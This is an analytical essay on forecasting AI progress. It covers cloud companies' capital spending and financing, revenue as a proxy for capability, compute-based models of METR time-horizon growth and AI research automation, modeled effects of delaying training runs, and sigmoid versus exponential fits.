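Capital spending cannot grow 70% a year for long while the cash that pays for it grows 23%. The ratio of the two rises by 38% each year (1.70 / 1.23). In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that capital spending at the five large cloud companies would overtake their operating cash flow around the third quarter. By PYMNTS's count, the five spent $31.8 billion more in their latest quarter than their operations generated, and only Microsoft covered its spending from operating cash. The others can use savings, borrow or issue shares, but they then depend on investors who are getting nervous. In Bank of America's November survey, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of these companies to announce a spending cut within six months.

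Borrowing has been easy so far. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes nearly $50 billion of debt for data centers and chips for Anthropic, which had less than $9 billion in annualized revenue when it announced the project. About $34.5 billion of the debt pays for Google's AI chips. Broadcom promised to cover part of the losses on most of this chip debt if Anthropic stopped paying. The largest protected portion pays 5.75% interest, while the unprotected portion, which is also repaid after the rest, pays 8.5%. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the first limit on frontier compute. This is a reasonable reading of one case, but the support comes from suppliers that profit from the sales. Google backs the data center loans, and its parent company's capital spending now exceeds its operating cash flow.

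Physical limits may constrain compute growth before funding does. Gigawatt-scale data centers take about two years to build, and developers need a power connection and permits before they can start. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion last quarter instead of the $50 billion it had planned because outside companies delivered computing capacity late. The long lead time also helps forecasters, since most of the large sites that will open in the next two years are already under construction. Growth in chip supply has slowed too. Epoch AI notes that new computing power grew about 6× in 2023 and 2.5× a year since. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and could reflect a lull between chip generations.

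By taking a larger share of the world's AI compute, leading laboratories have grown their own compute faster than the total supply. In an illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches 80% within five. After that, they can grow only about as fast as the world's total. Sustaining 4× growth would then require the whole industry's capital spending to grow about 2.7× a year (4 / 1.49). Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach about $19 trillion in 2030, well over a tenth of the world's economic output. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

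Estimates of when the slowdown will come range from 2027 to after 2030. The consensus in Vanguard's chart is that capital spending will reach about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then stay between $1.1 and $1.2 trillion through 2030. If so, the computing power added each year would grow only as fast as performance per dollar, about 1.5× a year instead of 2.5×. Growth in the installed total would slow more gradually, to about 1.9× in 2028, 1.7× in 2029 and 1.6× in 2030, assuming nobody retires old chips.

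Analysts' recent forecasts have been far too low, however. The Next Web (2026) reports that their consensus for AI capital spending in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July. Alphabet alone expects to spend more than $300 billion in 2027, 50% more than in 2026. In Epoch AI's median scenario, the largest training cluster keeps growing at its present pace until 2030, when limits on power and chip manufacturing cut investment growth to 20% a year. A forecaster can be fairly confident of rapid growth through 2027 or 2028 because of construction already under way, but has little evidence for any particular slowdown date after that.

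### Revenue as a proxy

Revenue can serve as a proxy for capability as well as for the money available to buy compute. Todd calls it a favorite "benchmark" because it is the hardest to game, since customers will not keep paying for a useless model. By Todd's count, the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google, grew 3.2× in 2024, 4.7× in 2025 and at an annualized rate of 8× in early 2026. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports almost the same growth rates for OpenAI and Anthropic together, whose annualized revenue rose from $2.1 billion at the start of 2024 to $105 billion in August 2026.

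The acceleration comes partly from Anthropic's growing share of the total. A total grows at the average of its parts' growth factors, weighted by their shares at the start of the year. OpenAI's revenue has been growing 3× to 4× a year and Anthropic's about 10×. If they grow 3.5× and 10×, the total grows about 4.2× when Anthropic starts with a tenth of it and 5.5× when it starts with 30%, as it did at the beginning of 2026. The total can therefore accelerate even if neither company does. Anthropic did speed up, more than tripling its annualized revenue in the first quarter, but You and Bye see signs of slower growth since. The two companies' combined revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter and then took about four months to double again.

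These figures are "run rates", which scale a recent period's revenue up to a full year. At a fast-growing company they are much higher than reported revenue. *Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter* (Lipschultz and Metz, 2026) gives a quarterly total equivalent to $46 billion a year, but by the end of July the run rate had reportedly reached $65 billion. For sales through cloud platforms, Anthropic also books the customer's full payment, while OpenAI books only the share it receives.

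A larger problem is that revenue can grow while capability stands still. You and Bye expect that if models stopped improving tomorrow, sales would keep rising for some time as more customers adopted them. Revenue also depends on market position. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, although Epoch AI judges that open Chinese models such as DeepSeek's are not too far behind in quality. Compute spending can also grow more slowly than revenue. In 2025, revenue grew 4.7× while OpenAI's compute spending only tripled, so a forecaster who assumed that spending would keep pace with revenue would have predicted too much compute. Extending the revenue trend far enough also gives implausible results. You and Bye calculate that at 3× a year, AI revenue would match the size of today's world economy in about six years.

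### Which causes which

Better models bring in revenue that pays for more compute, as You and Bye point out, so spending and capability would rise together even if compute contributed little. Consider two simplified cases:

- Capability doubles every year because methods improve, whatever companies spend. Investors see the rising chart and triple their spending each year.
- Companies triple their spending each year for reasons of their own, and each tripling of compute doubles capability.

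In both cases, capability plotted against spending on log scales is a straight line with a slope of 0.63 (log 2 / log 3). But if spending growth slowed from 3× to 1.7× a year, capability would keep doubling every year in the first case and grow only 1.4× a year in the second.

The truth is probably a mixture, since training does need compute and investors do respond to results. Two equations describe it, with K for capability and C for compute:

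log K = α × log C + u

log C = β × log K + v

Here u covers everything else that improves models, such as better methods, and v covers everything else that affects spending, such as interest rates. A forecaster wants α, the elasticity of capability with respect to compute. But when u rises, capability rises, and investors then pay for more compute. A regression of capability on compute attributes some of the gain from u to compute, so the fitted slope tends to be higher than α if β is positive.

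The order of events does not show whether compute spending caused capability gains, because investors act on forecasts. Lenders arranged much of the financing for Anthropic's data centers before its revenue jumped in 2026, because they expected revenue to keep growing. Their spending would have come before the capability gains whether compute caused those gains or investors had simply extended the trend line and invested accordingly. Sometimes it is easier to see spending respond to capability gains. Anthropic's revenue rose sharply as its coding agents improved in late 2025 and early 2026, and its compute spending reportedly doubled between the first and second quarters, from about $3 billion to $6 billion.

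To estimate α, a researcher needs compute to change for a reason unrelated to how good the models are. Possible reasons include power shortages, export controls and data center delays such as those that held up Microsoft in 2026.

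## The case for forecasting capability from compute

The main objection to extrapolating capability by date is that inputs drive capability. Forecasters who start from compute accept this and argue that forecasts should track inputs instead of dates.

Better methods supply roughly half of the growth in effective compute. Defenders of this view argue that these methods also depend on compute, because researchers find them mainly by running experiments, which need chips. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. This fits the argument, since a company would be unlikely to spend so much on experiments unless they were useful. Whitfill and colleagues turned the argument into a short mathematical model.

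### From compute growth to horizon growth

The model relates growth rates to each other. The growth rate r of a quantity is the natural logarithm of the factor by which it grows in a year. Compute that quadruples every year has a growth rate of ln 4 ≈ 1.39, and compute that doubles every year has exactly half that rate, ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

The first equation makes the time horizon h a function of effective compute, with A for algorithms and C for training compute:

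h = F(A × C)

If a 1% rise in effective compute raises the horizon by γ%, then γ is the elasticity of the horizon, and the growth rates follow:

r_h = γ × (r_A + r_C)

Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45 by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama and Qwen families. At that value, ten times as much effective compute multiplies the horizon by 2.8, and doubling the horizon takes about 4.6 times as much effective compute.

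The second equation describes how methods improve. Economists use the same form for research in general:

dA/dt = k × A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute that a laboratory spends on experiments, k is a constant, and λ and β are positive numbers. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of algorithms:

r_A = k × E^λ / A^β

More experiments raise this rate by an amount that depends on λ. Past progress lowers it because researchers find the easy improvements first, and β sets how quickly the remaining ones get harder.

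Suppose that experiment compute grows at a constant rate. If methods improve so fast that A^β outgrows E^λ, the fraction shrinks and progress slows down. If methods improve too slowly, the fraction grows and progress speeds up. The rate therefore settles where the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, which happens when β × r_A = λ × r_E, or

r_A = (λ/β) × r_E

Algorithms can improve at a steady rate even though each improvement is harder to find than the last, as long as the compute used for experiments keeps growing exponentially.

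Whitfill and colleagues then assume that training and experiments each take a constant share of R&D compute, so both grow at the same rate r as the total. Substituting into the equation for horizon growth gives their main result:

r_h = γ × (1 + λ/β) × r

From 2019 to 2025, both the horizon and R&D compute grew at nearly constant rates. Since λ and β are constants, γ must have been constant too, so F is a power law, with the horizon proportional to (A × C)^γ. If the power law continues to hold, the horizon's growth rate will remain a fixed multiple of compute's, so halving the growth rate of compute would also halve that of the horizon.

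Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. The multiple is then 0.454 × 1.95 = 0.89, so if compute quadruples each year, the horizon grows 4^0.89 = 3.4× a year. Kwa and colleagues measured the same growth, but the inputs are so uncertain that the match is only weak evidence. When Whitfill and colleagues estimated algorithmic progress from horizon growth, they got 3.5× a year, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.9× to 37×.

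The claim that compute causes the horizon to grow comes from the two equations Whitfill and colleagues assumed, not from the historical trends.

### Why the labor assumption matters most

The second equation has no term for labor, human or AI, because Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute for experiments limits research and that extra researchers would not speed it up. They consider this assumption plausible, and it keeps the mathematics simple. They note that the assumption rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without more compute.

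Adding AI researchers to the equation shows why. Suppose better methods let the same chips run more AI researchers, so that their number grows in proportion to A, and suppose labor has a weight of θ in research and compute a weight of 1 − θ. With a fixed stock of chips, dA/dt is then proportional to A^(1−β+θλ). If θλ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as A rises. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.67 for θ at OpenAI, which makes θλ/β equal to 0.64, below the threshold of 1. This counts only the increase in the number of AI researchers, so the true figure is higher if they also get better at research.

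Whitfill and colleagues also tried including human staff, whose number at OpenAI has grown about 1.6× a year. In that version, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Labor has two-thirds of the weight in research, but the result barely changes because staff numbers grow much more slowly than compute. This reasoning does not extend to AI labor, which can grow faster than compute.

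OpenAI asked its researchers how much of their team's compute they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months, and separately how much of its headcount. The median answers were 30% of compute and 40% of headcount. If both losses would hurt research equally, and research output is a weighted product of compute and labor, labor's weight is ln 0.7 / (ln 0.7 + ln 0.6) = 0.41. By this rough estimate, compute matters more than labor, but labor still matters substantially. The estimate may overstate labor's importance, since people may be reluctant to trade away colleagues.

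### What a compute slowdown would do

The proportional rule converts any change in compute growth into a new doubling time:

new doubling time = old doubling time × log(old compute growth) / log(new compute growth)

Suppose compute has grown 4× a year while the horizon doubled every seven months, and compute growth then falls to 2× a year. Log 4 is twice log 2, so the doubling time becomes 14 months. Going from 3 hours to 167 hours, a working month, takes 5.8 doublings, or 3.4 years at the old pace and 6.8 at the new one.

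| Compute growth per year | Doubling time | Time from 3 hours to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 4× | 7 months | 3.4 years |
| 3× | 8.8 months | 4.3 years |
| 2× | 14 months | 6.8 years |
| 1.5× | 24 months | 11.6 years |

Growth of 1.5× a year is roughly what a laboratory would get if its spending stopped rising and it gained only from cheaper chips.

These figures assume that algorithmic progress slows as soon as compute growth does. In the second equation, algorithmic progress approaches its new rate gradually, with a half-life of ln 2 / (λ × r_E). If λ is 1, the half-life is six months when compute quadruples every year and one year when it doubles. Allowing for this lag shortens the 6.8 years to about 6.3. Whitfill and colleagues ignore the lag because it is small compared with the periods they forecast.

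The model predicts much slower progress if compute growth stops completely. With the same parameter values, the horizon would grow only about 2.4-fold over five years if R&D compute were frozen, compared with about 460-fold if compute kept quadrupling. Researchers would still find better methods, but more and more slowly.

Whitfill and colleagues did not need separate values for γ, λ and β in their own forecast, because they multiplied future compute growth by the past ratio of horizon growth to compute growth. To estimate future compute, they converted OpenAI's internal spending projections into operations, assumed that operations per dollar would keep improving at the 2018–2025 rate, and held growth after 2030 at its 2029–2030 level. This moves the forecast date for a one-month horizon at 50% reliability from 2029 to 2033. At 80% reliability, the date is about seven years later than on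 the simple trend.

The delay is longer at 80% reliability because models reach that milestone later, so more of the remaining distance falls in the slow period. If the growth rate halves when one milestone is two years away and another is five, they become four and ten years away. The forecast delays a one-week horizon at 50% reliability, which models reach sooner, by only about two years.

These delays may be too short. When Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes, extra compute lengthened the horizon slightly less at the largest scales than a power law would give. They refitted the model to allow for this, and the delay to the one-week horizon grew from two years to seven. In that version, each further doubling of the horizon takes more compute, so a slowdown in compute growth causes a longer delay. The evidence for these smaller gains comes from only two model families.

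However, the starting point has moved since the forecast was published in November 2025. Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours in March 2026, which leaves 3.4 doublings to reach one month. Even if each doubling took 14 months, a model would get there in early 2030. If the horizon keeps doubling every 4.3 months, a model will get there in mid-2027, before OpenAI's projected slowdown begins. The forecast date of 2033 is therefore probably too late. A slowdown around 2028 would matter more for longer horizons and for tasks that need high reliability.

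Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to build time. On that estimate, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2035, compared with around 2030 on the 2025 trend. With performance per dollar improving 49% a year, compute would grow about 2.3× a year on average instead of 3.3×. If the faster path corresponded to a seven-month doubling time, the slower one would correspond to about ten months.

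Epoch AI also notes that long lead times limit a laboratory's total compute more than they limit the size of its largest training runs, which might still grow 5× a year. That would break the assumption of constant shares. Suppose growth in total R&D compute falls from 4× to 2× a year, but the laboratory's main training runs start at a tenth of the total and keep growing 4× a year. Horizon growth would at first fall to about 73% of its old rate, instead of 50%. The laboratory could sustain this for only about three years, because the training runs' share of its compute would double every year, leaving less for experiments.

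### Models that count AI labor

Compute-based forecasting is older than the time horizon metric. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), by the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, traces it back to estimates of how many operations the human brain performs each second. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra instead estimated how much computation it would take to train a system like the brain. Cotra projected training compute, added expected algorithmic progress to get effective compute, and estimated when effective compute would reach that requirement, with a median date for AGI of 2050.

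Tom Davidson's takeoff model keeps Cotra's way of setting the requirement but adds a feedback loop. It divides research on AI software and hardware into many tasks and specifies how much more effective compute is needed to automate all of them than to automate 20%. As AI automates more tasks, research speeds up, which raises effective compute and lets AI automate still more. With Davidson's own settings, AGI arrives in 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson forecasts that AI would go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to 100% in about three years.

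Epoch AI's GATE model also includes the wider economy. In the model, automation raises economic output, which feeds back into AI progress. Under the median settings, AGI arrives in 2034.

The December 2025 version of the AI Futures Project's AI Futures Model estimates the effective compute needed to automate all of a company's coding by extrapolating METR's time horizon, rather than by comparison with the brain. Forecasters choose the horizon they think corresponds to full automation, and the model adjusts the path to it for slower growth in compute and staff, for AI's help with research, and for the chance that each doubling gets easier. A second stage covers "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. As AI writes more of the code, compute for experiments becomes the main limit, so further progress depends increasingly on choosing better experiments. In most simulations,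 software contributes more to progress toward AGI than training compute does.

The main weakness of the 2025 version was its dependence on the time horizon. The researcher Thomas Kwa, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, reports that a single setting, which controls whether horizon doublings get easier, could move the date of full coding automation from 2028 to 2049. Kwa replaced the model's 33 parameters with eight and dropped the time horizon entirely. The simpler model, published in February 2026, has two equations:

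dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

f = σ(v × (log(C × S) − log E₅₀))

S is software efficiency, which plays the same role as A in Whitfill and colleagues' model. L is the number of human researchers, C is compute, and f is the fraction of research tasks that AI can do. E₅₀ is the effective compute at which AI can do half of those tasks, and v sets how quickly automation spreads as effective compute grows. The exponents α and ζ give the returns to labor and compute.

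The first equation adds labor to the law of motion used by Whitfill and colleagues. People work only on the tasks that AI cannot do, so automating a fraction f of the tasks puts 1 / (1 − f) times as many people on each remaining task. Automating half the tasks doubles the human effort on the rest, and automating 99% multiplies it by 100. AI does its own tasks so fast that they never delay the work.

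Most of Kwa's parameters are what he calls "basically educated guesses". He assumes that in January 2026 software efficiency was growing 5× a year and AI could do between a quarter and a half of research tasks. He also assumes that compute grows 2.6× a year until 2029 and more slowly afterwards, and that the number of researchers doubles every year until 2029. The median simulation reaches 99% automation in 2032.

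Feedback from AI labor changes the projected date of 99% automation only slightly. At the midpoints of Kwa's ranges for the share of tasks already automated and the speed of automation, effective compute must grow about two-million-fold for automation to reach 99%. At a constant 13× a year (5 × 2.6), that takes 5.7 years, until late 2031. The full model, which includes the feedback, gives a slightly later date because slower compute growth and harder research problems offset the extra AI labor. The weight of labor also has little effect, since automated labor and compute are both growing quickly. The date depends more on how fast improvements get harder to find and how much effective compute it takes to automate more tasks.

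| Model | What improves methods | Central forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra (2020) | Projected separately, with no automation | AGI in 2050 |
| Davidson | Compute, human labor and AI labor | AGI in 2040 |
| GATE | As in Davidson, with feedback from the economy | AGI in 2034 |
| Whitfill and colleagues (2025) | Compute for experiments only | One-month horizon at 50% in 2033 |
| AI Futures Model, 2025 version | Compute, human labor, AI labor and research taste | Full coding automation in late 2030 |
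| Kwa (2026) | Compute, human labor and AI labor | 99% of AI research automated in 2032 |

The AI Futures Model forecast uses the settings of Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers. Lifland's own median was mid-2032, because he expected the model to contain unknown errors and to underestimate limits on training data.

The models that include AI labor differ on how far compute can replace labor. In Kwa's model, unlimited compute with a fixed number of researchers would produce unlimited progress. The AI Futures Model's developers consider this implausible and treat compute and labor as partly dependent on each other, so a shortage of either holds research back. Kwa replies that the ratio of compute to labor changes too little before full automation for this to matter much.

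Recent evidence suggests that AI labor matters more than any of these forecasters expected. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times faster, based on METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. Less than three months earlier, they had used the AI Futures Model to forecast the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026, and even their most aggressive settings put it below 4%. They now expect AI to be able to replace all human AI researchers sometime in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down.

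This is the strongest evidence against Whitfill and colleagues' labor assumption. If only the amount of experiment compute mattered, AI agents could not have sped up progress at all. They might have made experiments more productive, for example by catching errors before a run starts. If so, compute could become the limit again once the easy savings run out. METR saw no clear bottleneck to further acceleration. But as Mowshowitz notes, Anthropic redacted its analysis of the possible bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check the most important finding here.

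A 1.7× speed-up would also offset most of a compute slowdown. If it lasted while compute growth halved, and the two effects simply multiplied, the horizon would grow at 85% of its old rate. Its doubling time would rise from seven months to about eight, instead of the 14 expected without the speed-up. But the two effects may not be independent, because AI systems that do research also run on the laboratory's chips.

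### The modeled effect of delaying one training run

In November 2026 Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining, in which a model learns from a very large body of text, is usually the largest single training job. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he wanted time to better secure the model's weights and improve its alignment (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

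In the AI Futures Project's modeling, delaying a model by six weeks postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5–7% of the delay. Lifland (2026) reports this result in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* but thinks it is slightly too low.

The estimate is so low because Anthropic delayed one run and kept the rest of its research going. Its staff and existing models can still run experiments and improve methods, and the new model benefits from six more weeks of that work when pretraining begins. In the earlier equations, the delay temporarily holds back C but barely slows the growth of A.

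Measures that interfere with research have much larger modeled effects:

| Measure | Modeled median delay |
|---|---|
| Delay one pretraining run by six weeks | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| Wait 14 days before using each new model for AI research | 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| Wait 60–90 days | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months, for the same two milestones |
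| Cap capabilities research at 15% of compute from January 2027 | About 1 year to the start of rapid AI-driven progress |

The waiting periods keep new models out of research without changing the compute budget. The delays accumulate because each improved model has to wait before it can help create the next one. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the same group's takeoff model and found that a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are not longer because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

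The 15% cap comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), which gives the example of a company that uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research. The cap would cut that compute by a factor of 4.3. The model of Whitfill and colleagues gives a similar delay. If R&D compute falls by that factor and then resumes growing 4× a year, it takes about 13 months to regain its previous level, and the horizon eventually ends up about that far behind.

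This agreement is useful because the two models treat labor so differently, although the 64% figure is an example, not a measurement of any company. The estimate of two to three days comes only from the AI Futures Model. It would be too low if progress depended more on new, larger models than the AI Futures Project assumes, for instance because some abilities appear only after a bigger pretraining run. The model had badly underestimated AI's contribution to research only weeks earlier, so its figures for any of these measures could be well off.

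## The case that the trend will flatten or steepen

A straight line on a log scale means that each doubling of the time horizon takes as long as the one before. Some researchers expect the doublings to slow until the horizon stops growing, while others expect them to speed up until AI can do tasks of any length.

### A curve that levels off

No quantity can grow exponentially forever. Cases in an epidemic multiply quickly at first, then more slowly as fewer people remain to infect, so the running total follows an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* accepts that all exponentials eventually end this way, but objects to using that as a reason to expect AI progress to slow soon. An epidemic is limited by the size of the population, but nobody knows the limit on AI capability, so a forecaster who expects a plateau soon has to find signs of it in the data.

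Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, looked for those signs in METR's results. They took 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025, and fitted a sigmoid to their 50% time horizons:

h = γ × σ(δ₁ × d + δ₂)

Here d is the release date, γ is the ceiling, and δ₁ and δ₂ set how steep the curve is and when it rises. A sigmoid is steepest at its inflection point, where it has reached half its ceiling. The best fit put that point at 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper came out. Kwa and colleagues had also tried a sigmoid, but its inflection point lay far in the future, and they ruled out a near-term plateau.

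METR argues that sigmoid fits are unreliable as long as growth shows no sign of slowing. The left side of a sigmoid looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data can produce "wildly different asymptotes", meaning ceilings. When the horizon is a tenth of its ceiling, an exponential that started out identical is only 11% higher. At the inflection point, halfway to the ceiling, the exponential is twice as high. In a January note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) puts the historical error in a model's horizon at about a factor of two in each direction. Researchers therefore can't detect a bend from a single model's result until the curve is about halfway to its ceiling.

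### Base capability multiplied by reasoning

Ge and colleagues also offer an explanation of why growth might have looked exponential until now. They suggest that base capability, which comes mainly from more data and larger models, grew quickly and then began to level off. Reasoning, which companies began to train into models with o1-preview in September 2024, then took over as the source of growth. Their second model multiplies the two:

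h = γ₁ × b(d) × (1 + γ₂ × r(d))

The functions b, for base capability, and r, for reasoning, are sigmoids in the release date, with r set to zero for models without reasoning. They are multiplied because reasoning is of little use without a strong base model but makes a strong one much better. The fit put the inflection point of b at 21 November 2024 and that of r at 6 June 2026.

Little evidence supports the date for base capability. Most models in the sample released after October 2024 use reasoning, so the data contain almost no direct measurements of base capability after it supposedly began to level off. The fit has to divide each later model's horizon between b and r, and a different division would change both dates.

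Ge and colleagues support the model with a theorem about products of sigmoids. They take k sigmoids of equal steepness, with inflection points a distance α apart (at least 2):

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα)

Before time zero, they prove, f stays within a factor of five of an exponential that grows as e^(kx). After the last inflection point, at kα, f stays between one quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling itself. In between, it is approximately

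f(x) ≈ exp(−(α/2) × (k − x/α)²)

The growth rate of this expression is k − x/α, which is roughly the number of sigmoids that have not yet flattened. With three sigmoids, the growth rate falls from 3 to 2 when the first flattens, then to 1, then to 0. Growth continues until the last inflection point, as the theorem requires, but each doubling takes longer than the one before. In METR's data since 2019, doublings have instead become faster.

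The fitted model avoids this problem because of the "1 +" in its formula. In the theorem, every sigmoid grows exponentially from the start. In the fitted model, reasoning multiplies the horizon by 1 until it arrives, then by a factor that grows and levels off. A series of such technologies can keep growth close to exponential. For example, if a new one arrives every two years and each eventually multiplies the horizon by ten, the horizon grows about 3.2× a year on average, close to the 3.4× that Kwa and colleagues measured.

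On this view, anyone who extends METR's line is predicting that breakthroughs as large as reasoning will keep arriving. Ge and colleagues agree that such breakthroughs have been common in the past decade, but see no guarantee that they will continue. People who defend extrapolating by date would accept that they are making this prediction, since they expect companies to keep finding new sources of improvement.

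### Errors in minutes and errors in logs

Ge and colleagues compare the curves by mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between fitted and measured horizons. The size of the errors implies that the horizons are in minutes, so taking the square root gives a typical error in minutes.

| Curve | What the fit tried to match | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | Horizons | 27.37 | 5 minutes |
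| Base × reasoning, both sigmoids | Success or failure on tasks | 203.69 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | Logarithms of horizons | 339.93 | 18 minutes |
| Base × reasoning, both splines | Success or failure on tasks | 511.80 | 23 minutes |
| Base × reasoning, both exponentials | Success or failure on tasks | 2,874.67 | 54 minutes |

A spline is a flexible curve made of joined polynomials. The single sigmoid has by far the smallest error in the table, but it is also the only curve fitted to minimize that error. METR's exponential was fitted to minimize errors in the logarithm of the horizon instead.

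Suppose a curve puts GPT-2's time horizon at one minute when the measured value is 2 seconds, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max's at 140 minutes when the measured value is 173. In squared minutes, the error for Codex Max is more than 1,000 times the error for GPT-2. In squared logarithms, the error for GPT-2 is about 260 times the error for Codex Max, because the curve is off by a factor of 30 for GPT-2 and 1.24 for Codex Max. A fit in raw minutes therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models and hardly at all on those from 2019 to 2023.

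Fitting METR's data in logs works better than fitting them in raw minutes. The uncertainty in METR's estimates is roughly a constant factor, so in minutes it is widest for the newest models. For GPT-5.1 Codex Max, the 95% interval ran from 81 to 411 minutes. Minimizing squared error in raw minutes therefore gives the most weight to the measurements with the largest errors. A forecaster who wants to weight recent models heavily, because they think old ones are a poor guide to current progress, can drop the old models and still fit in logs.

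The last row of the table shows how much the fitting method matters. A model that multiplies two exponentials can reproduce METR's single exponential by setting the contribution of reasoning close to zero, so it would have done at least as well if both fits had minimized the table's error, but it did more than eight times worse. The table therefore can't show whether a sigmoid or an exponential describes AI progress better. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that they judged every curve on the same data they fitted it to.

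### Models released after the fit

The ceiling of the single sigmoid is a better test. The curve passes close to the horizons of o3 (94 minutes, April 2025) and Grok 4 (109 minutes, July 2025), so its value at the inflection point is about 100 to 110 minutes. Its ceiling is twice that, or about three and a half hours.

Claude Opus 4.5 had already passed that ceiling. METR published an estimate of 289 minutes for it in December 2025, seven weeks before the paper appeared, but the paper's 15 models do not include it. The interval for that estimate ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, so this model alone does not refute the curve, but later models do. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, and Claude Mythos Preview had one of at least 16. METR measured both on its larger task suite, which raised estimates for recent models by as much as 55% (METR 2026). Raising the ceiling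 by 55% brings it to 5.7 hours, still well below the 8.5-hour lower bound of METR's interval for Mythos Preview.

Forecasts that assumed steady growth were also too low. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, revisits a January forecast that the best time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. By early March, it had already reached about 12 hours.

The model with separate base and reasoning curves did better, but its projection was also too low. It stayed close to METR's exponential until July 2026 and then leveled off. The seven-month trend that Kwa and colleagues published passes through a little under five hours in mid-2026, so Mythos Preview was above both projections months before they diverged. The model projected that reasoning would be halfway to its ceiling by June 2026 and base capability nearly flat, which would leave room for only about one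 more doubling, to roughly ten hours. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a working week.

These results count against the particular curves more than the paper's main point. Ge and colleagues write that their goal is "not to establish a rigorous forecast of our own" but to show how fragile forecasts of exponential growth are, and they call continued exponential growth plausible. METR's original line did prove fragile, although it was too low, not too high. The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that the data do not support exponential growth, which has held up poorly. The version for the machine learning conference ICML, *Position*, keeps both statements and calls for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

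### Why horizons might jump to any length

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, made the best-known argument for acceleration when METR published its first chart in 2025. If an AI system could reliably do any task that takes a professional ten years, a constant exponential trend implies that it would still need four more doublings, and perhaps two more years of progress, before it could do tasks that take 160 years. Kokotajlo finds this implausible, because an AI that can manage a ten-year project presumably has the skills for a longer one. He concludes that the horizon must at some point become unlimited, and that growth must become faster than exponential before then.

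A second version of the argument concerns skills. An AI that can do tasks only up to some length must lack skills that longer tasks require. People need many new skills to go from six-minute tasks to one-hour tasks, but probably fewer to go from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks. Suppose an AI learns 40 skills a year and lacks 80 for tasks of 1 to 10 hours, another 40 for tasks of 10 to 100 hours, another 20 for the next tenfold step, and so on. The steps then take two years, one year, six months, and so on, so after four years the AI can do tasks of any length, even though it has learned at a constant rate.

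The argument's weak point is its assumption that AIs learn skills at a constant rate. Skills for long projects may be harder to learn, because there are far fewer examples of year-long projects to train on than of hour-long ones, and each example takes more computation to process. If each step requires half as many new skills as the last, but each skill takes twice as long to learn, the acceleration disappears. Skills also come in degrees. An AI might gradually improve at planning or at noticing its own mistakes and never reach a point where it has fully learned them. Kokotajlo accepts that skills come in degrees but thinks this changes little.

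Another objection is that the jump comes from how people define the horizon. The time a chess grandmaster would need per move to beat the best computer rose steadily for years, then became infinite once computers were unbeatable, although their playing strength did not jump. An infinite horizon may likewise mean only that AI has overtaken people. METR's own definition might not produce a jump at all, because it uses the time that successful people took. Andrew Wiles needed about seven years to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but most mathematicians would never have succeeded. An AI that completed half of all such tasks might already outperform every human expert, yet its horizon would be a finite seven years.

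The definition affects what the argument implies for forecasts. If AI learns long-task skills faster and faster, milestones such as a one-month horizon will come sooner. If the argument is only that an exponential never reaches infinity, it gives no reason to expect those milestones sooner. It instead adds a requirement for AGI, so a forecaster who thought a long finite horizon was enough should expect AGI later.

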